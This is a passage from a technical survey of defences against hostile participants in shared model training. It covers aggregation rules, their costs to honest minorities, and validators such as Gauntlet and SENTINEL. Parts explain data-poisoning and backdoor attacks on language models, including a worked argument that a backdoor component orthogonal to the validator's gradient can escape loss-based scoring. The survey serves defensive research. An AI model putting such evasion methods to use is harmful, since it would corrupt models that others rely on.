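The geometric median, another of the earlier voting rules, is the point z that minimises the sum of its distances to the updates, Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖. With one parameter, it equals the ordinary median. With many parameters, it treats each update as a whole, and the result need not be any participant's actual update. Because the distances are not squared, a very distant update pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one. According to *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), its convergence proof needs a low-noise condition similar to Krum's.

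*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from a reference point, normally the combined update from the previous round.

1. The coordinator subtracts v from each update.
2. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to exactly τ.
3. It averages the differences and adds the result to v:

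   v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With n participants and a limit of τ, no participant can move the result by more than τ/n in one pass. For example, with seven participants and a limit of 0.2, two bad ones can shift it by at most 0.06, however large their updates are. Covenant-72B also limited each participant's influence by scaling updates, but it did not compare them with the previous round.

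Centred clipping takes much less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates. Karimireddy and colleagues also say that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, whereas a coordinator needs to compare individual updates to find a median or a Krum score. But if participants clip their own updates before encrypting them, the coordinator needs proof that they did so.

### Small deviations inside the honest range

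Suppose the two bad participants send 0.9 instead of −10. An honest participant also sent 0.9, so no rule can identify the bad participants from this round's values.

| Rule | Result with two values at −10 | Result with two values at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Honest average, for comparison | 1.04 | 1.04 |

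Every rule now gives a result slightly below the honest average. The plain average does as well as the median, and Krum does worst. Krum chooses the value with the lowest score. The three values at 0.9 are one another's nearest neighbours, so each scores 0.01, while the honest 1.0 scores 0.02. The two bad participants got their value chosen by matching each other and one honest participant.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes the same effect in real training. The attackers coordinated small deviations that stayed within the normal variation among honest updates, without needing to see the other participants' data. By controlling less than a quarter of the participants, they cut accuracy by 50% on three standard small-image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of objects and animals). The defences consistently selected the hostile updates and discarded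 honest ones. The same approach planted backdoors, and did so without lowering accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A bias that may be harmless in one parameter can add up to a large error across a whole model. If a result is off by 0.04 in each of a million parameters, its total distance from the honest average is 0.04 × √1,000,000 = 40. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the best possible rules avoid this growth. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the square root is about 270,000. Rules with better guarantees used to be too slow for large networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents the first rule that strongly limits bias and has a running time almost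 proportional to the amount of data.

Rules that compare whole updates have a related weakness. Two honest updates to a large model can be far apart because tiny differences in many parameters add up. An attacker can send an update that is equally far from the honest ones but concentrate the difference where it does the most harm. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) prove that this leeway grows with the number of parameters. They use it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to steer training towards ineffective models, even though the rules provably converge.

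The proposed remedy, Bulyan, first uses a rule such as Krum to select a group of updates, then combines the middle values for each parameter within that group. This greatly reduces the leeway for bad updates. But Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f bad ones, so tolerating two takes eleven participants instead of Krum's seven.

### Using each participant's history

A small bias can also accumulate over many rounds. As the parameter drifts, the honest participants' gradients push it back, and it settles where they cancel the bias. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each round separately can eliminate the resulting error. In simple cases the extra loss is at least proportional to b·σ²/μ, where b is the Byzantine share, σ² is the noise in honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Even a small bias can therefore add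 a lot of loss if the curve is nearly flat there.

They propose that each participant send a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum:

new average = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · old average

With β at 0.99, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. In the example, honest values typically lie about 0.1 from the honest average, so a value of 0.9 is unremarkable in a single round. Over 100 rounds, most of the random variation cancels out, and honest participants' averages would lie within about 0.01 of one another. A participant who always sent 0.9 would still be 0.14 from the honest average and would stand out. An honest participant with unusual data might stand out too.

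Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 participants training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five of the participants were hostile in most of the attacks, and eleven were hostile in one. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost all the tests.

The method relies on the same participants being Byzantine throughout. The paper proves that no algorithm can remove the error if different participants can misbehave in each round. An attacker who rejoins under a new name would also start with a clean history. The paper suggests registering participants in advance, which suits a consortium much better than a permissionless run such as Agora.

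Attackers have also adapted to defences that use past updates. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) review an attack designed to exploit momentum, and they find in case studies that every existing defence has its own weak point. They recommend that the coordinator switch between several rules as conditions change. Switching improved average performance and avoided some of the worst failures, but a new attack they designed still worked against the combination.

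### Whether new rules are needed

Robust rules can do harm even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest participants who all had the same mix of data, in which half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, because rare digits produce unusual updates, which these rules treat as errors. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem. The test was severe, because each participant computed its gradient from a single image, but the researchers warn that language data often have similarly uneven distributions.

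One response is to make the updates more alike before applying the familiar rules. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) presents such a method, called FoundationFL. In each round, the coordinator does the following.

1. It records the largest and the smallest value that anyone proposed for each parameter, which gives two extreme updates.
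2. It measures how far each participant's update is from the nearer extreme.
3. It selects the update that is furthest from both and makes copies of it, normally half as many as there are participants.
4. It applies the median or the trimmed mean to the original updates and the copies together.

This procedure would copy 0.9 if applied to the seven numbers with two at −10. The median of the enlarged set would also be 0.9, slightly worse than the ordinary median. The method does much better on real models, where an update has many parameters. The table below shows the share of wrong answers when a fifth of the participants carried out an attack aimed at the median and trimmed mean.

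| Data | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attacked | Median, attacked | Median with copies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 32% | 23% | 5% |
| Pictures of clothes | 18% | 38% | 35% | 18% |
| Movement data from phones | 5% | 38% | 16% | 9% |
| Shopping records | 17% | 60% | 48% | 24% |

Fang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets against twelve attacks. With 45% of the participants hostile, the error on handwritten digits stayed at or below 12%. The method also stopped the backdoors they tried. On CIFAR-10, two backdoor attacks succeeded 84% and 91% of the time against the ordinary median, but only 2% and 3% when the coordinator added copies.

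A coordinator rarely knows how many participants are hostile, so one experiment tested the effect of guessing wrong. With 100 participants, discarding the 30 highest and 30 lowest values kept the error on digits at 7% or less, whether 10 or 20 participants were hostile.

The theoretical support is weaker than these results. The proof assumes a loss with a single valley, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the coordinator creates the extra updates from its own clean data, while the method copies a participant's update. The researchers assume that attackers know the rule and every honest update but not the copies. But the copies follow from the updates by a fixed formula, so such an attacker could work them out. The results show that old rules can perform far better with careful preparation, but not whether they would withstand an attacker who plans around that preparation.

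### Tests on language models

Most of the evidence for robust aggregation comes from small image classifiers. The largest network named in the FoundationFL experiments, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, while Covenant-72B has more than 6,000 times as many.

In one of the earlier tests on language, Gorbunov and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, a model with about 18 million parameters, on Wikipedia text while almost half of the participants were hostile. Their method combined centred clipping with random checks in which participants repeated one another's calculations, so the result does not show how well clipping works alone. The test also left out the subtle attacks in which hostile updates fall within the normal variation among honest ones. The checks require all participants to have access to the same training data, so they would not work for a consortium whose members keep their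 records private.

More recent work concerns fine-tuning, usually with LoRA, in which participants train a small set of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged. Tao and colleagues, whose experiment on eroded refusals appeared in the previous section, report that traditional statistical defences fail in this setting. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence on versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 with roughly a billion parameters. The defence compares groups of updates with one another and with earlier versions of the model, then reduces the influence of those that do not fit. Accuracy was 1.21% higher than with existing defences. But the models only had to sort news articles and questions by topic, which is much easier to measure than how a chatbot answers people.

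These rules do not carry over to pipeline parallelism, where each participant holds a slice of the model. A bad participant there sends corrupted numbers directly to the next slice, where they do damage before any averaging. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted checking machines between the slices. Each checker keeps a running average of the numbers that normally pass through and flags a participant whose numbers deviate too far from it. The system removes a participant after five violations, or immediately after a very large one. Participants can clear violations by behaving normally for 100 steps.

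The system worked with language models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 machines. Across more than 75 versions of the attacks, it caught the most damaging ones most reliably and sometimes missed weaker ones. However, it requires trustworthy checkers, honest machines holding the first and last slices, and an initial period in which everyone is honest. The attacks also aimed only to disrupt training, so these results don't cover a backdoor that barely changes the loss, like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single slice.

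### What a convergence guarantee promises

Papers on robust aggregation often prove that training "converges" despite Byzantine participants. The result of Karimireddy and colleagues for robust aggregation with momentum is a good example. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it reads

average squared length of the gradient over T rounds ≤ √[ (σ²/T) · (1/n + b) ]

where σ² is the noise in honest gradients, n the number of participants and b the Byzantine share. The gradient is that of the loss the honest participants are trying to reduce. As the number of rounds grows, the right-hand side approaches zero. The guarantee therefore promises that training will lower this loss until it reaches a nearly flat place, where small changes to the parameters hardly reduce it further.

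The formula also shows how much attackers can slow training. With 100 participants, all honest, the term in the last brackets is 0.01. If ten of them are Byzantine, it is 0.11, so reaching the same limit can take eleven times as many rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the loss changes smoothly, the honest participants estimate the gradient of the same loss without systematic error, and the Byzantine participants stay the same throughout. Many proofs also assume that participants send one gradient per round, while participants in Covenant-72B took 30 local steps before each exchange. Even when these conditions hold, the error bounds can be loose. For centred clipping, the proof covers a Byzantine share of at most 10%, and at that share it allows an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants.

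The loss of a neural network is flat at many points, and some of these points give poor models. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that attackers can steer training towards one of them without preventing convergence, so the coordinator still has to test what the finished model can do.

The guarantee does not exclude a backdoor either. A backdoor barely affects the average loss, so a model can reach a flat place with or without one. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks they study. Some robust rules, such as FoundationFL, have stopped particular backdoors in experiments, but those results are evidence about the backdoors tested and do not follow from the convergence proof.

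Convergence also does not mean that the model's values are acceptable. The proof takes the honest participants' loss as given, and "honest" means only that they follow the procedure. If their conversations teach the model to answer dangerous requests, a robust rule will help it learn to do so.

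## Telling an attacker from an honest dissenter

Suppose ten participants each propose a change to a parameter that affects how readily a medical assistant refers people to a doctor. Eight send +1 and two send −1. If the two are attackers, the right update is +1, the average of the eight honest proposals. But all ten may be honest, and the two may be hospitals that already receive too many needless referrals, in which case the right update is the average of all ten, +0.6.

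The coordinator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same result in both. The two right answers are 0.4 apart, so the result must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the cases.

Plain averaging gives 0.6, which is right if everyone is honest and wrong if the two are attackers. A rule that meets the previous section's definition of robustness for two Byzantine participants must return exactly +1, not a compromise such as 0.8. The definition lets the error grow only with the spread of the honest updates, and eight identical updates have no spread. The two participants therefore have no influence, even if they are honest.

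### Limits that apply to every rule

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this argument. For any training method, there are participants on whom it ends with an error of at least

squared length of the honest participants' average gradient ≥ constant · b · ζ²

where b is the Byzantine share and ζ² is the heterogeneity, a limit on how far honest gradients lie from their average (as a mean squared distance). More rounds or more computation cannot reduce this error, because the coordinator still doesn't know who is honest.

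The example with ten participants shows where the product of b and the spread comes from. Suppose a share b of the participants sends −1 and the rest send +1. The honest average is 1 − 2b if everyone is honest, and 1 if those sending −1 are attackers. These averages are 2b apart, so any estimate is off by at least b in one of the two cases. The spread when everyone is honest is 4b(1 − b), so the squared error, which is at least b², is more than b/4 times the spread. With b at 0.2, the spread is 0.64 and b/4 times the spread is 0.032, while the squared error is at least 0.04.

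Honest participants may also disagree more at some stages of training than at others. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe this with two numbers:

spread of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · (squared length of their average)

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best compromise, where the honest participants' pulls cancel out. B measures how quickly disagreement grows away from that point. They prove that no method can guarantee a useful result once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This is one half only if B is zero, and it falls to a quarter if B² is 2. Below that point, the unavoidable error is proportional to

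G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)·f)

With 100 participants and B² = 2, the fraction is 0.17 for 10 Byzantine participants, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24. In an experiment with ten honest participants who each held images of a single digit, four robust rules consistently failed when more than a quarter of all participants were hostile.

Some disagreement is noise from small samples, which more data can remove. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, show that B² shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each participant uses per round. With enough examples, the lower breakdown point no longer applies, but an error remains that depends on how much the participants' own best models differ. The proofs cover only regression (fitting a formula to numerical data), but the distinction between sampling noise and real disagreement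 matters for any shared run, because more data does not change what a participant wants.

Karimireddy and colleagues identify one way around the limit. If a single model can satisfy every honest participant, their gradients all approach zero together, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model in another direction stands out. They argue that large networks usually have enough parameters for one model to do this. That may well be true when participants contribute different languages or subjects, but it can't be true when two participants want opposite answers to the same question.

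Attackers can also do more damage when honest participants differ widely. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors jointly estimated how differently a system treated two groups. Attackers could shift a median or trimmed mean from one honest auditor's value to another's, which did little harm when the values were close. When the auditors asked very different questions, the errors rose to as much as 0.25 for the median and 0.21 for the trimmed mean.

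### What filtering costs honest minorities

A rule that discards unusual updates will also discard updates from honest minorities. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues found that standard robust methods can filter out honest participants with rare data.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect without any attackers. Twenty honest participants held different handwritten digits, some much more common than others. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy and the median only 80%. Using more images per update would not have helped, because the participants' data differed. It would have solved the problem in the previous section's similar test, where everyone had the same mix of digits.

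Overall accuracy can hide such losses, so *BOBA* (2022) also reports the largest drop in any class's recall, the share of that class's examples that the model recognises. MultiKrum, which averages several of the most typical updates, usually had good overall accuracy, but its recall still dropped noticeably on some classes.

The most detailed measurements come from hospital data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested standard rules on heart patients' records from four hospitals and images of skin lesions from six centres, keeping the real division of data between sites. The table shows accuracy in percent when every participant was honest.

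| Rule | Heart, overall | Heart, worst-served hospital | Skin, overall | Skin, worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70.9 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| Median, equal weights | 72.8 | 69.8 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 73.4 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| Average, data weights | 74.3 | 63.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Median, data weights | 73.8 | 58.8 | 48.9 | 33.5 |

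With equal weights, the median reduced the influence of whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. Among the heart hospitals, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, whose influence fell to about half of an equal share. The worst-served hospital still did better than under plain averaging, so a loss of influence does not always reduce accuracy. Among the skin centres, the largest lost the most influence, which shows that a dissenter can be the participant with the most data, and overall accuracy fell.

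Weighting centres by how much data they held caused a different problem. One centre held 53% of the skin images, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43% with the weighted median and 74% with the weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their own patients by leaving the joint training.

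Malkani also measured the effect of excluding an honest participant by repeating the training without each hospital in turn. Under the equal-weight median, geometric median and centred clipping, losing either of the two largest heart hospitals lowered performance by 15 to 19 percentage points. When the same hospital stayed and attacked, its updates lowered performance by at most 2.6 points more than the loss of its honest data did. A coordinator that expels a large honest hospital by mistake could therefore do more harm than an attack that the rule mostly contains. The model also performed worse on the excluded hospital's own patients, by 34 points in the worst case.

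A robust rule can make a subtle attack worse for the minority. In the heart data, one attack stayed within the normal variation of honest updates. It hardly affected the worst-served hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the median. These results come from simple models and very small consortia, so the figures would probably differ for a language model.

Privacy protection may add to the harm. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks with ten participants, using the median to combine their updates and adding random noise to hide individual records. Under the strongest privacy setting, the detector found 52.5% of one rare kind of attack and 20% of another, which had only five examples in the test data. They hypothesize that the noise makes rare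 but honest updates resemble hostile ones, so the median suppresses them. The low detection rates appeared even without hostile participants.

### Signs that a participant has different aims

A coordinator can look for evidence beyond the values a participant sends in one round. Several signs can suggest that a participant is pulling the model in another direction, but each also has an innocent explanation.

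**Loss under the shared model.** The coordinator can ask participants to report the model's loss on their own data. A high loss may indicate an attacker, an honest participant whom the model serves badly, or difficult data. Existing methods respond to it in opposite ways. FedASL, which *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) uses as a comparison, gives less weight to participants whose loss is far from the median, so it can reduce the influence of a neglected minority. APPA, the adaptive rule for combining preferences, gives more weight to badly served groups, which means a participant can gain influence by pretending to be neglected.

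The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the cosine between two participants' gradients is negative, a small gradient step that lowers one participant's loss will raise the other's. This is direct evidence of a conflict, but it does not show who is at fault. An attacker who reverses an honest update and an honest participant who wants exactly the opposite both produce a cosine of −1.

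Updates can also be suspiciously similar. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, since one person may be posing as several. But two rural hospitals with the same kinds of patients could also send similar updates. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) groups FoolsGold with defences that compare distances between updates, and warns that such methods rely on participants having similar data.

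The coordinator can group participants by their updates or, as in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), by their losses. Clustering can reveal two groups, but it can't show whether either is malicious, because two colluding attackers form a cluster just as two like-minded hospitals do.

Attackers can also join an honest cluster. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all the attackers copy one honest participant's update. Each copy looks normal, but that participant's data now count several times. When 5 of 25 participants did this, a model trained by combining updates by their median recognized handwritten digits with 91% accuracy when all participants had the same mix of digits, and 64% when their mixes differed.

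Worker momentum makes a small constant bias easier to see over time, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that lasting differences between honest participants also remain. A sudden change is ambiguous too, since it could come from a hacked server or a new scanner. Some defences described in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) select participants by their past record. This disadvantages newcomers, and a patient attacker can behave well until it has earned enough trust.

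A consortium can ask each member what it wants from the model, then compare the answer with what the member's update does. If a hospital asks for fewer referrals, the coordinator can apply the hospital's update to a copy of the model and measure the referral rate along with other behaviours. If the update also weakened the model's refusals, that would need an explanation. The change might reveal a hidden aim, or it might be an accidental side effect, since many behaviours depend on the same parameters.

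The comparison works only if the coordinator measures the behaviour that matters. *Fairis* (2026) makes this point about attacks that make a model unfair to some group while keeping its accuracy close to normal. A rule that compares distances can't distinguish these attacks' updates from ordinary ones, and only measuring fairness reveals them.

Secure aggregation prevents most of these checks.

### Mixing updates before combining them

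The coordinator can make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule, without deciding who is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the coordinator randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and passes the averages to the rule. Groups of two halve the typical squared distance between honest inputs, but they can also double the share of bad inputs, because averaging an attacker's update with an honest one produces a bad input.

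The table shows percent accuracy on handwritten digits when participants hold different digits. The first two columns of figures are from the test without attackers, and the last two are from the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, groups of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Krum | 90 | 93 | 37 | 53 |
| Median | 80 | 96 | 64 | 79 |
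| Geometric median | 83 | 97 | 79 | 91 |
| Centred clipping | 99 | 99 | 92 | 93 |

Bucketing helps most where the original rule does badly. Plain averaging does well throughout both tests because neither includes a wildly wrong update, but a coordinator can't count on never receiving one.

If the coordinator used the median, bucketing the ten updates into pairs would not help the two dissenting hospitals. At least three of the five pairs would average +1 no matter how the updates were paired, so the median would stay at +1. With four dissenters, bucketing would change the median from +1 to 0 in 20 of every 21 possible pairings, much closer to the overall average of 0.2. But if those four were attackers, bucketing would let them move the result from the right answer to 0.

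Small consortia can rarely use bucketing. Malkani notes that there must be more than twice as many groups as attackers, which is impossible with four participants. With six, it is possible only if there is a single attacker, and it leaves only three groups. Without bucketing, four participants have little protection from being ignored. As *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* points out, with four participants the median and trimmed mean both average the middle two values of each parameter and drop the other two.

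*Fixing by Mixing* introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, which avoids random groups by replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself. In the example, each +1 has eight neighbours at +1, so it doesn't change. Each −1 is averaged with the other −1 and six values of +1, so it becomes 0.5. The median is still +1, and the two hospitals look less extreme only because the averaging has replaced most of what they sent with the majority's value.

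The method brings the robustness of most standard rules against attackers close to the theoretical optimum, and it takes about as much computation as Krum. In a test with 17 participants, 4 of them hostile, and very different data, the median's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 19% alone, 43% with bucketing and 75% with neighbour mixing. The trimmed mean's lowest accuracy was 27%, 43% and 79%, respectively.

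### Learning how much to trust each participant

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) presents FedLAW, a method that learns each participant's share during training.

1. The coordinator collects a gradient from each participant and makes a trial step with the current shares.
2. Each participant reports its loss and gradient at the trial point.
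3. The coordinator raises the shares of participants whose gradients agree with the combined direction and lowers the shares of those with high losses.
4. It keeps a preset number of the largest shares, sets the others to zero and adjusts the rest to add up to one, with a cap on each.

The researchers argue that weighting participants equally after filtering can neglect rare kinds of data, and that learned weights can correct this among the participants who remain. They tested FedLAW with 200 participants on two sets of small images. On photographs of objects and animals, with 40% of participants training on false labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best competing method.

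FedLAW requires an extra exchange of messages in each round and always excludes a fixed number of participants. A coordinator that expects two attackers among ten participants would exclude two every round, even if everyone were honest. FedLAW also favours low losses, so an honest participant whom the model already serves badly is a likely candidate for exclusion. The proven upper bound on its error grows with the differences between honest participants, as the general lower bound would suggest.

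### Keeping more than one model

If the participants cannot agree on one model, the coordinator can keep several. *LiD-FL*, by Liu, Shan and colleagues, uses a list of candidate models. In each round, a randomly chosen participant trains one of them further, and the coordinator adds the result to the list. Everyone votes for the model with the lowest loss on their own data, and the coordinator deletes the one with the fewest votes. At the end, participants test the remaining models and choose one for themselves.

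When q models are kept, a group that makes up more than 1/(q + 1) of the voters can keep a model on the list by always voting for it. With a list of five, any group larger than a sixth of the voters can therefore keep its model by voting together, including the two hospitals. Two attackers could do the same, though nobody else would have to use their model. The method can work even when most participants are hostile, but its convergence proof assumes that honest participants' data all come from the same distribution.

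Personalised training goes further and gives every participant its own model. In Ditto, one such method, each participant minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the shared model. A stronger penalty exposes every participant to more of the damage done to the shared model, but with a weak one they train almost independently. *FedAA* (2024) reports that, under an attack that reversed updates, Ditto and another personalised method collapsed once more than 20% of participants were malicious. A dissenter with a personal model may therefore still need the shared model to be protected.

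### Who chooses the reference data

A coordinator with trusted data does not have to rely on the majority. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) describes a defence that uses a clean test set to measure how each update changes the model's loss and errors. FLTrust, which Liu and colleagues discuss, uses trusted data to compute a reference update. The coordinator weights each participant's update by its cosine similarity to the reference and ignores those with negative similarity. This can work even if most participants are hostile.

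It also gives an answer in the case of the ten participants, but the coordinator's choice of examples decides who counts as an attacker. If the coordinator's data produce a reference of +1, the two hospitals get no weight and the result is +1. If the data produce −1, the other eight get no weight and the result is −1. The participants send the same numbers in both cases.

Reference data is a reasonable way to settle questions of fact. People seldom dispute which digit an image shows, and a participant who labels every 3 as an 8 is wrong whatever its motives. But when participants disagree about when an assistant should refer someone to a doctor, the reference examples already contain an answer to that question. Whoever owns the reference data therefore defines what is normal and has more influence over the result than any participant.

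Liu and colleagues add that a sufficiently representative dataset can be hard to gather and may be unavailable when the data are private. Leaving a disputed or unfamiliar subject out of the reference data can also put honest updates about it at a disadvantage. If the data contain no Swahili, for example, an honest update from Swahili text may be almost perpendicular to the reference update and get hardly any weight.

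A consortium can reduce this power by writing the reference set together before training, so that members argue about examples they can read instead of lists of parameter changes. It can also limit the set to rules that all members accept. Members who disagree about referrals, for example, may still all want the model to refuse to explain how to poison someone. The coordinator could then use the set only to reject updates that make the model break these rules, and leave other disagreements to the members' chosen combining rule.

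## Checking each contribution before it is used

A coordinator can also examine contributions one at a time and leave out the bad ones before combining the rest. It can check whether the participant did the assigned work, whether the contribution improves the model, or whether it is harmless. A contribution can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a copy of someone else's good update improves the model, but the participant who submitted it did no work. Someone who does all the assigned training, but on poisoned text, may also have planted a backdoor.

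### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Covenant-72B's validator used a scoring method called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could help to train. Its main measure is how far an update lowers the loss on a random sample of the training text:

score = L(w) − L(w + β·u)

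Here L is the loss on the sample, w is the shared model's parameters, u is the participant's update and β is a small factor that keeps the trial step short. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002.

A participant's score can change a lot from one round to the next, but the ranking within a round is more stable. The validator also can't test everyone each round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five participants per round, ranked them, and adjusted a long-term rating for each, much as chess players earn ratings from a limited number of games.

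Because every participant can read the others' updates, someone could copy one, or register twice and submit the same update under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant some text for the round and computes the score twice, once on that text and once on random text. Training normally improves a model most on the text it was trained on, so an honest participant should score higher on the assigned text. The validator keeps a running average of the results, counting +1 when the score is higher on the assigned text and −1 when it isn't. A copier's average stays near zero, and the final score multiplies this average by the rating, so a copier's final score is also near zero, however good the copied update was.

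Rewards rise with the square of the final score, which discourages one person from posing as several participants. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, someone with ten graphics cards would earn ten times as much by registering once as by registering each card separately. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B also rescaled updates relative to their median size. An attacker can't raise the median much without controlling about half of the updates.

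In simulations, the ratings correctly separated an ordinary participant from one that trained on twice as much text and from one whose model was three steps out of date. The simulations did not include a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update could do damage before the sender's rating falls.

### How a useful update can carry a backdoor

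For a small trial step, the score is approximately −β·(g·u), where g is the gradient of the loss on the validator's sample and g·u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker sends u = h + p, where h is an honest update and p is an extra change that plants a backdoor. The score is then about

−β·(g·h) − β·(g·p)

The second term is zero if p is perpendicular to g, which means p has no immediate effect on the loss for ordinary text. A model with billions of parameters has an enormous number of such directions. The attacker could estimate g beforehand, because every participant has access to the training text. The attacker could also make up for a slightly harmful p by training on more text than other participants do, since Gauntlet rewards extra work.

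The update would also pass the comparison of assigned and random text, because h comes from real training on the assigned text. Rescaling limits the size of p in one round but does not stop the attacker from sending p again in the next. The validator would detect the backdoor if its sample contained the trigger, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. This argument does not show how well such an attack would work in a live run, and neither paper on Gauntlet tested one.

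Participants also have to trust the validator's scores. *PoCQ* (2026) proposes dividing validation among the participants, each of whom checks some of the others' updates and publishes evidence that anyone can recompute or challenge. This makes a dishonest validator easier to catch, but a backdoor that everyone's tests miss would still get through.

### Checking the signals between slices

SENTINEL checks the numbers passing between slices using four measures of how far they deviate from their running average, including the average difference and the share of numbers whose sign has changed. The limit for each measure depends on how much recent honest signals varied. Suppose the median deviation is 1.0 and the middle half of deviations lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The usual starting rule allows 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median, so SENTINEL flags anything above 1.6.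 It then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.

Dolatabadi and colleagues report detection in terms of F1, which combines precision (the share of removed machines that were hostile) and recall (the share of hostile machines that the system removed):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The headline F1 is above 90%, and it reached 100% for many single attacks on a 600-million-parameter model. Mixed attacks were harder to detect, with an F1 of 87% to 90% when three of every eight machines were hostile. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 machines, F1 was about 80%. Precision in that test was 95%, but recall was only 69%, so nearly a third of the hostile machines stayed in the run. The final loss was still 3.71, close to the 3.67 of a run without attacks.

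Some of the weaker attacks that SENTINEL misses still harm the model. It caught none of the machines that reversed the gradients they passed back, or that flipped the signs of 1% to 30% of the numbers in them. In the worst of these cases, the final loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which raises perplexity by about 19%. SENTINEL can also expel honest participants. In one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, where attackers sent out-of-date numbers, only 37.5% of the machines it removed were hostile.

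Besides its trusted machines and honest starting period, the method needs an honest majority among the copies of every slice. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment provides this with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of hostile machines is no more than

d·p/2 − p·√[(d/2)·ln(p/ε)]

where p is the number of slices and d is the number of copies of each. A run with seven slices and 47 copies of each, roughly the size of Agora's, could have up to 77 hostile machines among 329 and still have an honest majority everywhere with 99% probability. The guarantee fails if attackers can choose their slice.

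Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test planted backdoors and list them among the remaining threats. SENTINEL also does not check the separate step in which copies of the same slice average their updates.

### Bad content around a correct answer

In shared reinforcement learning, participants contribute answers, and a program usually scores them by checking the format and the final result. The program therefore tests whether an answer is useful, but it ignores most of the text. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They studied a common method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is

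Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

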